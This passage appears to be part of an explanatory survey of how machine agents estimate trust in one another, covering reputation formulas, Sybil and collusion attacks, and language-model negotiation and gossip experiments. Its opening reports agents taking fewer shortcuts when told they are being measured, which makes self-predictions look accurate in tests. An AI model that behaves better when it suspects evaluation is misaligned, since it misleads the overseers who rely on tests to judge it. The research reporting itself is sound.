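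In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted agents to cheat, telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for the previous version. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the chart covers a single environment, chosen because an earlier experiment had shown the most telling change there. The result is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line also told the agent what the test was measuring.

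This makes self-predictions hard to check. Suppose an agent takes shortcuts in 7% of tasks when it believes someone is measuring its behaviour and in 34% otherwise. If it predicts 7%, a test will confirm the prediction, even though the rate in ordinary use is nearly five times as high. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their controls cannot detect this problem. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use can reveal it. OpenAI has begun to track the gap.

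## How can one machine learn from experience how far to trust another?

Machines predict their own general tendencies poorly, and some behave differently when they suspect a test. An agent that has dealt with a machine before can instead use its record of those dealings. The record is one way to estimate p, the probability that a trustee does what the trustor expects. The trustor compares p with a threshold set by the stakes.

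### Marsh's formulas

In 1994 Marsh proposed a way of calculating trust that was simple enough to program into an agent. An agent x decides whether to cooperate with an agent y in a situation α by comparing two numbers. The first is situational trust:

Tₓ(y, α) = Uₓ(α) × Iₓ(α) × T̂ₓ(y).

- Uₓ(α) is the utility x expects from the situation, from −1 to +1.
- Iₓ(α) is the importance of the situation to x, from 0 to 1.
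- T̂ₓ(y) is x's general trust in y, estimated from similar situations in the past. It runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. Marsh excludes +1 because blind trust involves no thought about the other party.

The second number is the cooperation threshold:

threshold = perceived risk / (perceived competence + T̂ₓ(y)) × Iₓ(α).

Agent x cooperates if situational trust is above the threshold. Agents can differ in temperament. An optimist sets T̂ₓ(y) to the highest trust value it remembers, a pessimist to the lowest, and a realist to the average.

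In Marsh's main example, two agents each have to move a piece of furniture that is too heavy for one agent alone. One is deciding whether to accept the other's help. It puts utility at 0.8, importance at 0.5 and its average past trust in the other at 0.63, so its situational trust is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.252. It puts the risk at 0.4 and the other's competence at 0.7, so the threshold is 0.4/(0.7 + 0.63) × 0.5 = 0.150. Its trust exceeds the threshold, so it accepts. In a second version, with less trust and a more important job, situational trust is 0.17 and the threshold is 0.243. The agent would refuse unless it could arrange a safeguard, such as moving each piece a little way in turn.

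The formulas go wrong when trust is negative, as Marsh acknowledges. Suppose x distrusts y (−0.6) and thinks it barely competent (0.1), while utility is 0.8 and importance is 1. Situational trust is then −0.48. With a risk of 0.2, the threshold is −0.4, so x refuses. If the risk rises to 0.5, the threshold drops to −1 and x accepts, so the added danger makes x willing to rely on an agent it distrusts.

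Importance has no effect on most decisions, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The formulas also don't specify how trust should change after each interaction. In the experiments, Marsh raised or lowered trust by a percentage, a method he describes in the thesis as unsatisfactory in the long run.

### Counting good and bad dealings

Statistics offers a better-founded way to learn. Suppose the backup agent from the earlier examples makes a good copy with a fixed but unknown probability θ. Before any dealings, the assistant treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. For a given θ, the chance of a particular sequence of r good and s bad copies is θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ after those dealings is

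f(θ) = θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ / ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ dθ,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is a beta distribution. The probability that the next copy will be good is the average of θ under it:

p = ∫ θʳ⁺¹(1 − θ)ˢ dθ / ∫ θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ dθ.

For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇ is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!. Putting this into both integrals and cancelling gives

p = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

Jøsang and Ismail used this formula in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) to combine ratings from many customers, but it works equally well for one agent's own experience. With no dealings, it gives 0.5. Eight good dealings and two bad ones give 9/12 = 0.75, while 80 good and 20 bad give 81/102 = 0.79. Both records have a success rate of 80%, but the formula in effect adds one good and one bad dealing to each, which matters less as the record grows. A dealing can also count as partly good, so if a copy is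 missing half the files, the assistant can add 0.5 to both r and s.

### How certain is the estimate?

One good dealing out of two and 100 out of 200 both give an estimate of 0.5, but the second record is much better evidence. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, therefore keep a second number, certainty, alongside the probability:

c = ½ ∫ |f(θ) − 1| dθ.

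With no evidence, f(θ) equals 1 everywhere and certainty is 0. As evidence accumulates, f(θ) concentrates around one value and certainty approaches 1. If half the dealings were good, certainty is about 0.19 after two dealings and 0.82 after 200. Conflicting evidence lowers certainty. After ten dealings, it is 0.72 if all were good, 0.52 if two were bad and 0.45 if five were bad.

Another approach is to replace the estimate with a cautious one. The Wilson lower bound is roughly the lowest true success rate at which the observed record would still be unsurprising. For a success rate q over n dealings, it is

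(q + z²/2n − z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The bound is 0.49 for eight good dealings out of ten and 0.71 for 80 out of 100. If the stakes require a probability above 0.7, both records pass on the beta estimate, but only the longer one passes on the lower bound.

This caution delays trust. In the earlier example, the assistant needed p to exceed 0.8 before relying on the backup agent's report. If the backup agent has a perfect record, the beta estimate passes 0.8 after four dealings, while the Wilson bound takes 16. An agent that wants the best average result should use the beta estimate, because the expected value depends only on p. The lower bound makes more sense when a mistake would be irreversible, or when the uniform prior may greatly overestimate the reliability of the agents it is likely to meet.

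*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes software that settles contradictions between language-model agents, using the Wilson bound for high-stakes decisions. The software scores each claim by how recent it is, how good the evidence is, and how often its source has been right. It keeps a separate record for each subject, so an agent with a good record in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine.

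In a synthetic test, the software settled 58% of cases when it used the sources' track records, and 69% of those decisions were correct. When Jlassi and colleagues instead fixed trust in every source at 0.5, it settled 33%, and 63% of those were correct. The track records helped, at least in this test, whose designers had made some sources more reliable than others.

### Forgetting old evidence

The beta formula assumes that θ never changes. But the backup agent's owner may install a worse version, and a long good record would then hide the decline. The usual remedy is a forgetting factor γ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new result, the trustor multiplies its old counts by γ:

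r ← γr + (1 if good, otherwise 0), s ← γs + (1 if bad, otherwise 0).

ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, consider five good dealings followed by a bad one. Without forgetting, the bad one lowers the trust estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. With forgetting at γ = 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 0.75 to just under 0.5, so a single failure roughly cancels five successes.

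Whether forgetting is sensible depends on the trustee. If the trustee's behaviour is constant, forgetting throws away good evidence. Forgetting also limits how certain the trustor can become. With γ = 0.9, the total weight of all past dealings can never exceed 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so even an endless run of successes cannot raise the estimate above 11/12, or about 0.92. A trustor whose stakes require an estimate of at least 0.95 would therefore never rely on any trustee.

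ElSalamouny and colleagues found no established method for choosing γ. Wang and colleagues propose adjusting it automatically, giving the old record less weight when it predicted new outcomes badly. Jlassi and colleagues' software instead makes trust fade with time, halving its distance from 0.5 every 30 days. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 that does nothing for 30 days falls to 0.7.

### Good behaviour until the stakes rise

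Forgetting old behaviour does not protect against an agent that behaves well in order to cheat later, because its recent record is good too. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to dealings of higher value. Suppose a seller has completed 50 honest sales at $20 each and now offers something for $100,000. If every sale counts equally, the estimated chance that the seller will be honest is 51/52, or 98%. If each sale counts in proportion to its value, with a $100,000 sale counting as one, the 50 sales together count as only 0.01 of a sale and the estimate is barely above 50%. A cheat would therefore have to behave honestly in large deals first. The drawback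 is that a reliable agent gets little credit for small jobs.

A record shows only how the trustee acted under the incentives it faced at the time. Wang and colleagues state that their model assumes the trustee's reliability doesn't depend on incentives. That assumption is reasonable for a backup program that sometimes fails, but not for an agent that decides when to betray its partner. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, a run of small successes is better evidence of ability than of willingness.

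Marsh noticed that an agent that knows the trust formulas can exploit them by building up trust and then reversing its behaviour. Cutting trust sharply after a betrayal stops the agent from fooling the same victim twice, but it doesn't prevent the first betrayal. Other potential victims are safer only if the first victim can warn them.

### A saboteur among five negotiators

The formulas predate language-model agents, which can read a whole negotiation and judge everyone's conduct for themselves. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents could learn whom to trust and whether that knowledge helped them.

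In the TASMAN simulation, five agents negotiated a series of 20 projects, such as a permit scheme for kerbside freight depots. Each project had five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. Every agent had private scores for the options and a private minimum. In each round one agent proposed a deal and the other four voted, and the deal passed if at most one rejected it. If nothing passed within 15 rounds, the negotiation ended without agreement.

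One of the five agents was a saboteur that posed as an aviation safety board with ordinary interests but secretly did best when there was no deal. The four honest agents could always reach a deal without its vote, since every game had at least seven deals that met all four of their minimums. In the main setting, two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, instructed to reject offers that only just exceeded their minimum, and two were more flexible. A second setting had one hard bargainer and three flexible agents.

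Each agent kept only a private trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others between games, with no transcripts. After every game, the agents updated these scores in one of three ways.

- With the beta method, the model counted good and bad conduct in the transcript, such as keeping a commitment or inventing a new objection once others had met the old one. Ordinary code then applied the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Each game counted as at most one dealing, however many incidents the model reported.
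- With a rubric, the model calculated five measures of obstruction, such as how often an agent's vote had helped to sink a deal by the narrowest margin. It chose how to weight them.
- With free-form judgement, the model chose its own criteria.

For the second and third methods, the new score was 70% of the old one plus 30% of the latest assessment.

The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, because DeepSeek and GPT models reached agreement in over 94% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. By the fifth game in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments. Over all 20 games, free-form judgement worked best for Gemini (98%) and worst for Grok (75–89%), while the rubric worked best for Grok (95–97%) and worst for Gemini (74–77%). The beta method came second for both, at 89–95%, so it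 is the safest choice when nobody knows which method suits a model.

Free-form judgement had a weakness in that the models gave the most weight to consistency, and the saboteur was consistent. In one condition, Grok's hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while the flexible agents gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers' private reasoning suggests that they often treated steady rejection as a sign of reliability, although an agent can be predictable without being safe to depend on.

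With the beta method, by contrast, agents could not tell a known saboteur from a newcomer by score. The method raised the scores of honest agents to 0.75–0.80 but left the saboteur at 0.42–0.51, because the models reported much less bad conduct by the saboteur than good conduct by the others. A newcomer would have scored 0.5, and the agents saw only the score, without any measure of its certainty.

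Forgetting old evidence made little difference. When Sarker and colleagues recalculated the beta scores from the same evidence, the saboteur scored lowest in 91.0% of assessments with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and in 89.8% with no forgetting. The saboteur's aim never changed, so old evidence about it stayed relevant.

### The trust–agreement gap

Knowing who the saboteur was did not by itself lead to more deals. Sarker and colleagues compared agents with no trust scores, agents with only the scores, and agents with both the scores and instructions for using them. The instructions advised agents, for example, that an acceptable deal from trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and advised proposers to give up on a persistent blocker's vote and satisfy everyone else. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in agreement, with ranges covering the three ways of assessing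 trust.

| Condition | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one hard bargainer | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 41.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 36.5 |
| Scores only | 41.0–46.5 | 35.5–45.0 | 47.0–53.0 | 43.0–48.5 |
| Scores and instructions | 50.5–53.5 | 58.0–68.5 | 45.0–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 |
| Instructions, every score fixed at 0.5 | 36.5 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 31.0 |
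| Instructions, random scores | 46.5 | 55.5 | 46.5 | 33.5 |

Scores alone never raised the agreement rate by a statistically significant amount. The largest gain from combining scores with instructions was 23 percentage points, when Grok's rate rose from 45.5% to 68.5% in the setting with one hard bargainer. Random scores with the same instructions reached 55.5% in that setting, so accurate information about the others probably accounts for about 13 of the 23 points. Gemini identified the saboteur best, using free-form judgement, but its agreement rate did not change significantly in the main setting and rose by at most 16 points in the other.

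Sarker and colleagues define the trust–agreement gap as the agreement an agent loses by using its trust scores badly. The gap is the highest agreement rate the same model could reach with the same scores under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but if changing the instructions raises the agreement rate, the original gap was at least as large as that increase.

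To measure the effect of the instructions, they took the scores that Grok agents had formed without instructions and gave them to Grok agents that had the instructions. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0% for the beta scores, 37.0% to 65.0% for the rubric and 45.0% to 61.5% for free-form judgement. Agents that also formed their own scores under the instructions did not do significantly better or worse. The improvement therefore came from how agents used the scores, not from better scores. With two hard bargainers, agreement rose by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance.

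In the main setting, about 90% of Gemini's failed games and up to 48% of Grok's included a near miss, in which an honest agent proposed a deal that every honest agent could accept, but one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting it. These hard bargainers usually distrusted the saboteur, but they recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its rejection made their own vote decisive. One Gemini agent correctly predicted that the saboteur would vote no, then concluded that this meant "the deal's failure regardless of my vote", even though the deal could survive one rejection and the agent's own yes vote would have saved it.

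As in *Says Block, Still Acts*, where models judged an action unsafe and still preferred it, a correct judgement had too little influence on the choice. A trust score is only an estimate of p, and the agent still has to combine it with the voting rules and the stakes. The instructions helped Grok do this. Gemini's hard bargainers ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74–94% of the near misses, compared with 10–16% for Grok's.

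Part of the gap may also come from the experiment's design. The hard bargainers' role was to turn down barely acceptable offers until they had strong evidence that the others would concede no more. An agent that held out may have been following its role, and the extra instructions may have worked partly by allowing it to settle.

The test was also easier than some real cases because it had only one saboteur, whose goal was to make every game fail. If an agent had cooperated sincerely for 19 games and sabotaged only the last, all three methods would probably have given it a high score at the start of that game.

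## Can a machine rely on what others say about a stranger?

An agent that meets a trustee for the first time has no record of past dealings with it. Other agents may have dealt with the trustee, and the simplest way to use their experience is to add up the good and bad outcomes they report. If one agent reports 12 good and 3 bad copies by a backup agent, and another reports 6 good and 3 bad, the file assistant can count 18 good and 6 bad. The beta formula then gives 19/26, or about 0.73.

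*Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2005) gives two conditions under which such a sum is as good as first-hand experience. The trustee must behave the same way towards everyone, and the witnesses must report truthfully. The first condition fails if the backup agent takes more care over a large customer's files. The second fails if its allies exaggerate its successes or its competitors play them down.

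Simple addition also gives the most weight to whoever claims the most experience, so a liar can outweigh honest reports by inventing enough dealings. In one of Teacy and colleagues' examples, a trustee's reliability is estimated at 0.66 from the existing evidence. A witness who claims about 400 dealings, half of them bad, lowers the estimate to 0.61, while one who claims about 10,000, also half of them bad, lowers it to 0.51.

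### Discounting witnesses by their past accuracy

One defence against false reports is to ignore those that differ sharply from the average, but this works only if most witnesses are honest. Teacy and colleagues point out that if nobody has dealt with an agent before, the only others offering an opinion about it will be those with a reason to lie.

Their own system, TRAVOS, compares each witness's earlier reports with what happened afterwards. An agent using TRAVOS asks for reports only when its own experience is too limited for a confident estimate. It handles each report in three steps.

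1. It works out the reliability E that the report implies and finds which of several ranges E falls in, such as 0.6 to 0.8.
2. It looks up the earlier occasions when this witness gave a report in the same range and the agent then dealt with the trustee concerned. From the good and bad outcomes it calculates ρ, the probability that the true success rate after such reports lies in that range.
3. It moves the report towards "no information" by an amount that depends on ρ:

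Ē = 0.5 + ρ(E − 0.5), σ̄ = 0.289 + ρ(σ − 0.289).

Here σ is the report's standard deviation, which is small when the witness claims many dealings. The values 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation when every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent converts the adjusted values back into counts and adds them up as before.

Suppose a witness reports 70 good dealings and 30 bad ones. After ten earlier reports in the same range, seven dealings went well and three badly, which makes ρ about 0.54. The report then counts as only 4.3 good dealings and 2.4 bad ones. If the witness had claimed a hundred times as much experience, with 7,000 good dealings and 3,000 bad, the report would count as 6.4 good and 3.8 bad, an increase of fewer than four dealings in total.

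Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with a version of the beta reputation system that discards unusual reports. In each simulation, an agent with no experience of its own estimated the reliability of 101 service providers from the reports of 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random errors, and some lied by reversing the truth, reporting a provider with a reliability of 0.9 as if it were 0.1.

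Whenever any witnesses lied, TRAVOS did at least as well as the beta system. TRAVOS also improved as the agent gained experience of each witness, while the beta system did not, because it learned nothing about individual witnesses. The beta system had a small advantage only when every witness was error-prone and the agent had fewer than ten earlier dealings with each. When all 20 witnesses lied, both systems did worse than guessing 0.5 for every provider, though TRAVOS did less badly.

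Even TRAVOS needs enough earlier dealings with a witness to judge how reliable its reports are. When half the witnesses were liars and the agent had only ten earlier dealings with each witness, adding their reports to its own experience sometimes made its estimates worse. With 20 dealings, this no longer happened. TRAVOS also assumes that agents' behaviour does not change over time.

### Own experience, roles, witnesses and references

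Sometimes an agent can't find any witnesses. FIRE, a system that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, designed for this situation, combines four sources of evidence:

- the agent's own experience, with recent dealings counting for more;
- roles, using rules that the agent's owner writes, such as "ordinary sellers deliver slightly less than they promise";
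- witnesses, whom the agent finds by asking its acquaintances, who may refer it to theirs;
- references, which the trustee collects from past partners and carries with it.

Each source k produces a trust value Tₖ from −1 to +1 and a reliability ρₖ from 0 to 1. For ratings, reliability rises with their number up to a set limit and falls if they disagree. The owner also gives each source an importance Wₖ. The overall value is

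T = Σ WₖρₖTₖ / Σ Wₖρₖ.

Suppose an agent has no experience of a trustee and no relevant rule. Witnesses rate the trustee −0.2 with reliability 0.8, while the trustee's references rate it +0.9 with reliability 0.5. If the agent's owner considers both sources equally important, the combined trust value is T = (−0.16 + 0.45)/1.3 = 0.22. Halving the importance of references lowers T to 0.06.

References deserve less weight because a sensible trustee shows only its best ones, but they are nearly always available, even to an agent that has just arrived and knows nobody. FIRE assumes that some security method prevents the trustee from altering them. Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulation where every rating was honest, so their experiments don't show how well it works when raters lie.

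### EigenTrust

In a large network, few agents have met the same trustees, but chains of acquaintance may connect them. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, used such chains to give every member of a file-sharing network a single score. Members of these networks, called peers, download files directly from one another, and some send fake or damaged files. EigenTrust assumes that peers who provide good files also give honest ratings.

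1. Each peer i subtracts its unsatisfactory downloads from peer j from its satisfactory ones to get a local score sᵢⱼ.
2. It replaces negative scores with zero and turns the rest into shares that add up to 1: cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0). The shares stop a peer from gaining influence by awarding enormous scores. A peer with no positive scores gives its shares to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's founders.
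3. The shares form a matrix C, with one row for each rater. Peer i can judge a stranger k by asking the peers it knows and weighting their answers by its trust in them: tᵢₖ = Σⱼ cᵢⱼcⱼₖ. Each further multiplication by C extends the enquiry by one more link.
4. With enough multiplications, everyone arrives at the same list of scores, t. To stop a closed group from capturing the scores, each round also gives a fixed weight a to the pre-trusted peers, listed in p: t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap. The calculation ends when t stops changing.

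For a small example, take three peers, X, Y and Z, with X pre-trusted and a = 0.2.

| Rater | Local scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y: 6, Z: 2 | Y: 0.75, Z: 0.25 |
| Y | X: 5, Z: −3 | X: 1 |
| Z | X: 1, Y: 1 | X: 0.5, Y: 0.5 |

Each round applies these three equations to the previous round's scores:

X = 0.8(Y + 0.5Z) + 0.2
Y = 0.8(0.75X + 0.5Z)
Z = 0.8 × 0.25X

| Round | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
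| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Final | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Y's bad experience with Z has no effect on the result, because step 2 treats it as if the two had never met.

In the simulations, peers usually chose a source with a probability proportional to its score, but kept a 10% chance of choosing one with a score of zero so that newcomers could establish themselves. When 40% of peers were malicious and always sent fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers' mistakes alone would have made about 5% of downloads fake. The results were almost the same whether or not the malicious peers rated one another highly.

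Attackers were more successful when they also sent some real files. When malicious peers sent real files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. In another test, some malicious peers sent only real files and passed the reputation they earned to others, who sent only fakes. This group got about 5,000 fake files downloaded for every 500 real ones, twice as many as when each malicious peer sent a mixture.

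### Fake identities

A Sybil is one of several identities that a single party controls but presents as independent. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could flood the network with new Sybils and take over the 10% of downloads reserved for unknown peers. They suggested making each new member solve a puzzle that computers can't solve. That would not work in a network of machines, because it would exclude the legitimate members too.

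Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, goes further and says the claims that EigenTrust resists fake identities and collusion are false. In a simulated market, a single fake identity (a Sybil) measurably raised an attacker's score, and 50 of them more than doubled it. Groups of real users who gave one another top ratings also raised their scores.

In the three-peer example, suppose Z creates a fake peer, W, and the two rate only each other. Z's score rises from 0.11 to 0.21, while Y's falls from 0.36 to 0.23, leaving them almost equal. Without the weight on X, Z and W would eventually hold the entire score between them.

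The trick works only because X had given Z a quarter of its trust. If X had given Z none, Z and W would both score zero however highly they rated each other. Sybils can only multiply the trust that an attacker has already received from honest peers. This probably explains why the original simulations looked so good, since peers that always send fake files earn almost no trust from honest ones. EigenTrust does resist that kind of attacker, but Traupman is right about attackers with a partly good record.

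Traupman also objects that EigenTrust scores grow with the number of transactions, so they favour experienced peers over careful ones, and that the pre-trusted peers are a weak point. Sybils created by a pre-trusted peer had nine times the reputation of Sybils created by anyone else.

No adjustment can fully solve the problem while everyone sees the same scores. As Traupman reports, Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a reputation system can't be immune to Sybils if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who holds which identity. They also showed that some systems that do take identity into account are immune. Traupman's alternative calculates scores from the point of view of whoever is asking. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues later proposed stronger requirements for resisting what they call strongly beneficial attacks, in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work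 Systems* (2021).

### A good reputation for something else

A reputation can mislead even when every report is true, if the trustee earned it on a different kind of task. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied systems that keep a separate score for each skill. They used published results for 14 language-model agents on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent that was best with the phone app was not the best at payments or music. Sending every task to the best agent overall gave an average score of 0.743, while choosing the best agent for each app gave 0.784. Xia and Wang chose the agents and measured the gain on the same tasks, so the true gain is probably smaller. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010.

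Separate scores leave less evidence for each skill, so it is tempting to borrow some from related skills. Xia and Wang estimate an agent's ability at skill k as

Σ Wⱼnⱼoⱼ / Σ Wⱼnⱼ,

where nⱼ is the number of tasks the agent has done in skill j and oⱼ is its average score on them. The weight Wⱼ is 1 for skill k itself and a smaller number, β, for related skills. In a simulation with very different agents and one task per skill, borrowing cut the loss from choosing the wrong agent from 0.176 to 0.107.

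Borrowing also lets an agent use a reputation for easy work to gain one for difficult work. Xia and Wang added an attacker with a perfect record at taking notes and no experience with the phone app. Among the honest agents, performance on the two kinds of task was highly correlated, so borrowing seemed reasonable. With no phone tasks in the record, the attacker's estimate was (β × n × 1)/(β × n) = 1, for any β above zero and any number of note-taking tasks. After a single note-taking task, the system sent it the phone tasks. The loss from choosing the wrong agent rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible.

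Limiting how many easy tasks count would not help, because n cancels out. Refusing to borrow for an agent with no direct experience of the skill reduced the loss to zero. The attacker could get around that rule only by failing one phone task and then completing 64 note-taking tasks.

The one-task attack also depends on a weakness in the formula, which doesn't add one good and one bad dealing to the record as the beta formula does. If it did, with β = 0.1, one perfect note-taking task would raise the phone estimate from 0.50 to only 0.52, and 24 such tasks would raise it to 0.77.

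### Which design answers which attack

| Attack | What helps | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fake identities (Sybils) | Discounting witnesses with no history (TRAVOS); extra weight on pre-trusted peers (EigenTrust) | Large numbers of unknown witnesses; multiplying trust already earned |
| Whitewashing: dropping a bad record by registering again | Starting newcomers at zero (EigenTrust) | Escaping a bad record, at the cost of starting again; honest newcomers also suffer |
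| Collusion: separate parties praising one another | Checking reports against results (TRAVOS); pre-trusted peers (EigenTrust) | Doing good work and passing the reputation to a partner |
| Building a reputation on easy tasks | Separate scores for each skill, with no borrowing until there is direct evidence | A little direct experience and many easy successes |

TRAVOS gives limited protection against Sybils. If it uses five ranges, ρ is 0.2 for a witness with no history. A hundred new witnesses, each claiming 1,000 good dealings and no bad ones, would still raise the estimate for a stranger from 0.5 to 0.73.

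Whitewashing is hard to stop without penalising honest newcomers. The beta formula gives every newcomer a score of 0.5, so an agent with a lower score can raise it by registering again under a new identity. EigenTrust removes this advantage, but its newcomers depend on the 10% of downloads set aside for them.

### A register that anyone can join

ERC-8004 is an attempt to give AI agents public reputations. It is a standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, and it launched on Ethereum in January 2026. Registering or rating an agent costs almost nothing, and anyone can do either, except that an agent's owner or operator can't rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

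| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. A shared source doesn't prove fraud, and the percentages could be too high, because one company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

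Among agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain.

At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no proof of payment or link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly use. The ratings also lacked a common scale. Some reviewers scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100 under the same label, and some used the rating field to record an agent's revenue in dollars.

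The register's built-in summary is a plain average of ratings that can take almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the median agent would still need only one more top rating to pass 90. Xiong and colleagues recommend using a median, capping each reviewer's influence, and requiring evidence of a real transaction.

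The standard's designers did not intend the plain average to measure trust. In the specification, they warn about Sybils and ask users to choose which reviewers to count, much as EigenTrust relies on choosing pre-trusted peers. They expected other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. The researchers did not establish whether anyone had lost money by relying on a false score. On Base, the median agent had received only $0.70 in payments that they could trace.

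### Gossip among self-interested agents

Reports can also change how agents behave, because an agent that expects others to hear about its conduct has a reason to cooperate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language-model agents instructed to maximise their own long-term payoff. In each round of the main game, a donor decides whether to give up an amount c of its own payoff so that another agent gains a larger amount b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can never return the favour.

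Every donor becomes a recipient in the next round. If other agents refuse to help anyone known to have refused, a donor who refuses saves the cost c now but loses the benefit b one round later. An agent that discounts payoffs by a factor of γ per round therefore does at least as well by cooperating when γb ≥ c. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, it must value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. The main experiments used γ = 0.99.

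Without gossip, agents running on six of the eight models never donated. Those running on GPT-4o mini donated 36% of the time, and those on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, each recipient sent everyone a message about the donor's choice, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. Donation rates rose to between 60% and 100%, with DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode reaching 100%. The averages for Gemini (60%) and Qwen3 (69%) are uncertain by more than 20 points because they come from only five runs with very different results.

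When the agents knew which round would be the last, cooperation no longer made sense in theory. Most reasoning models then refused to donate, even with gossip, but some chat models kept donating. The reasoning models therefore seem to have cooperated for future rewards, and might stop if those rewards disappeared.

Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that praised each other, falsely criticized everyone else and never donated. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and helped the attackers less over time. Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 sharply reduced cooperation unless the agents had agreed in advance what the numbers meant. Even then, several models did worse than with full messages.

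Second-hand reports were unusually dependable in the game because every recipient who sent a message had just dealt with the donor it described, and the two attackers could not create more identities. The ERC-8004 registers had neither safeguard, so gossip would probably work much less well there unless reviewers had to show that they were separate parties and had dealt with the agents they rated.

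## Can machines cooperate by reading each other's code or plans?

A program's instructions are stored in a file, so another program can read them before deciding what to do. They are more direct evidence than a reputation, which shows how an agent behaved in the past, because they are the procedure that will make the program's next decision. People can promise to cooperate if you do, but they can't show you the mechanism that will determine whether they keep that promise.

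Reading each other's code can change the outcome of a single prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player), defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, as long as the other player's choice doesn't depend on yours. But if the other player's program reads yours, submitting a different program may change its choice.

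### Cooperating only with exact copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined two players who each submit a program to a shared computer. The computer runs both programs and lets each one read the other. A player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

If both players submit it, both score 2. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

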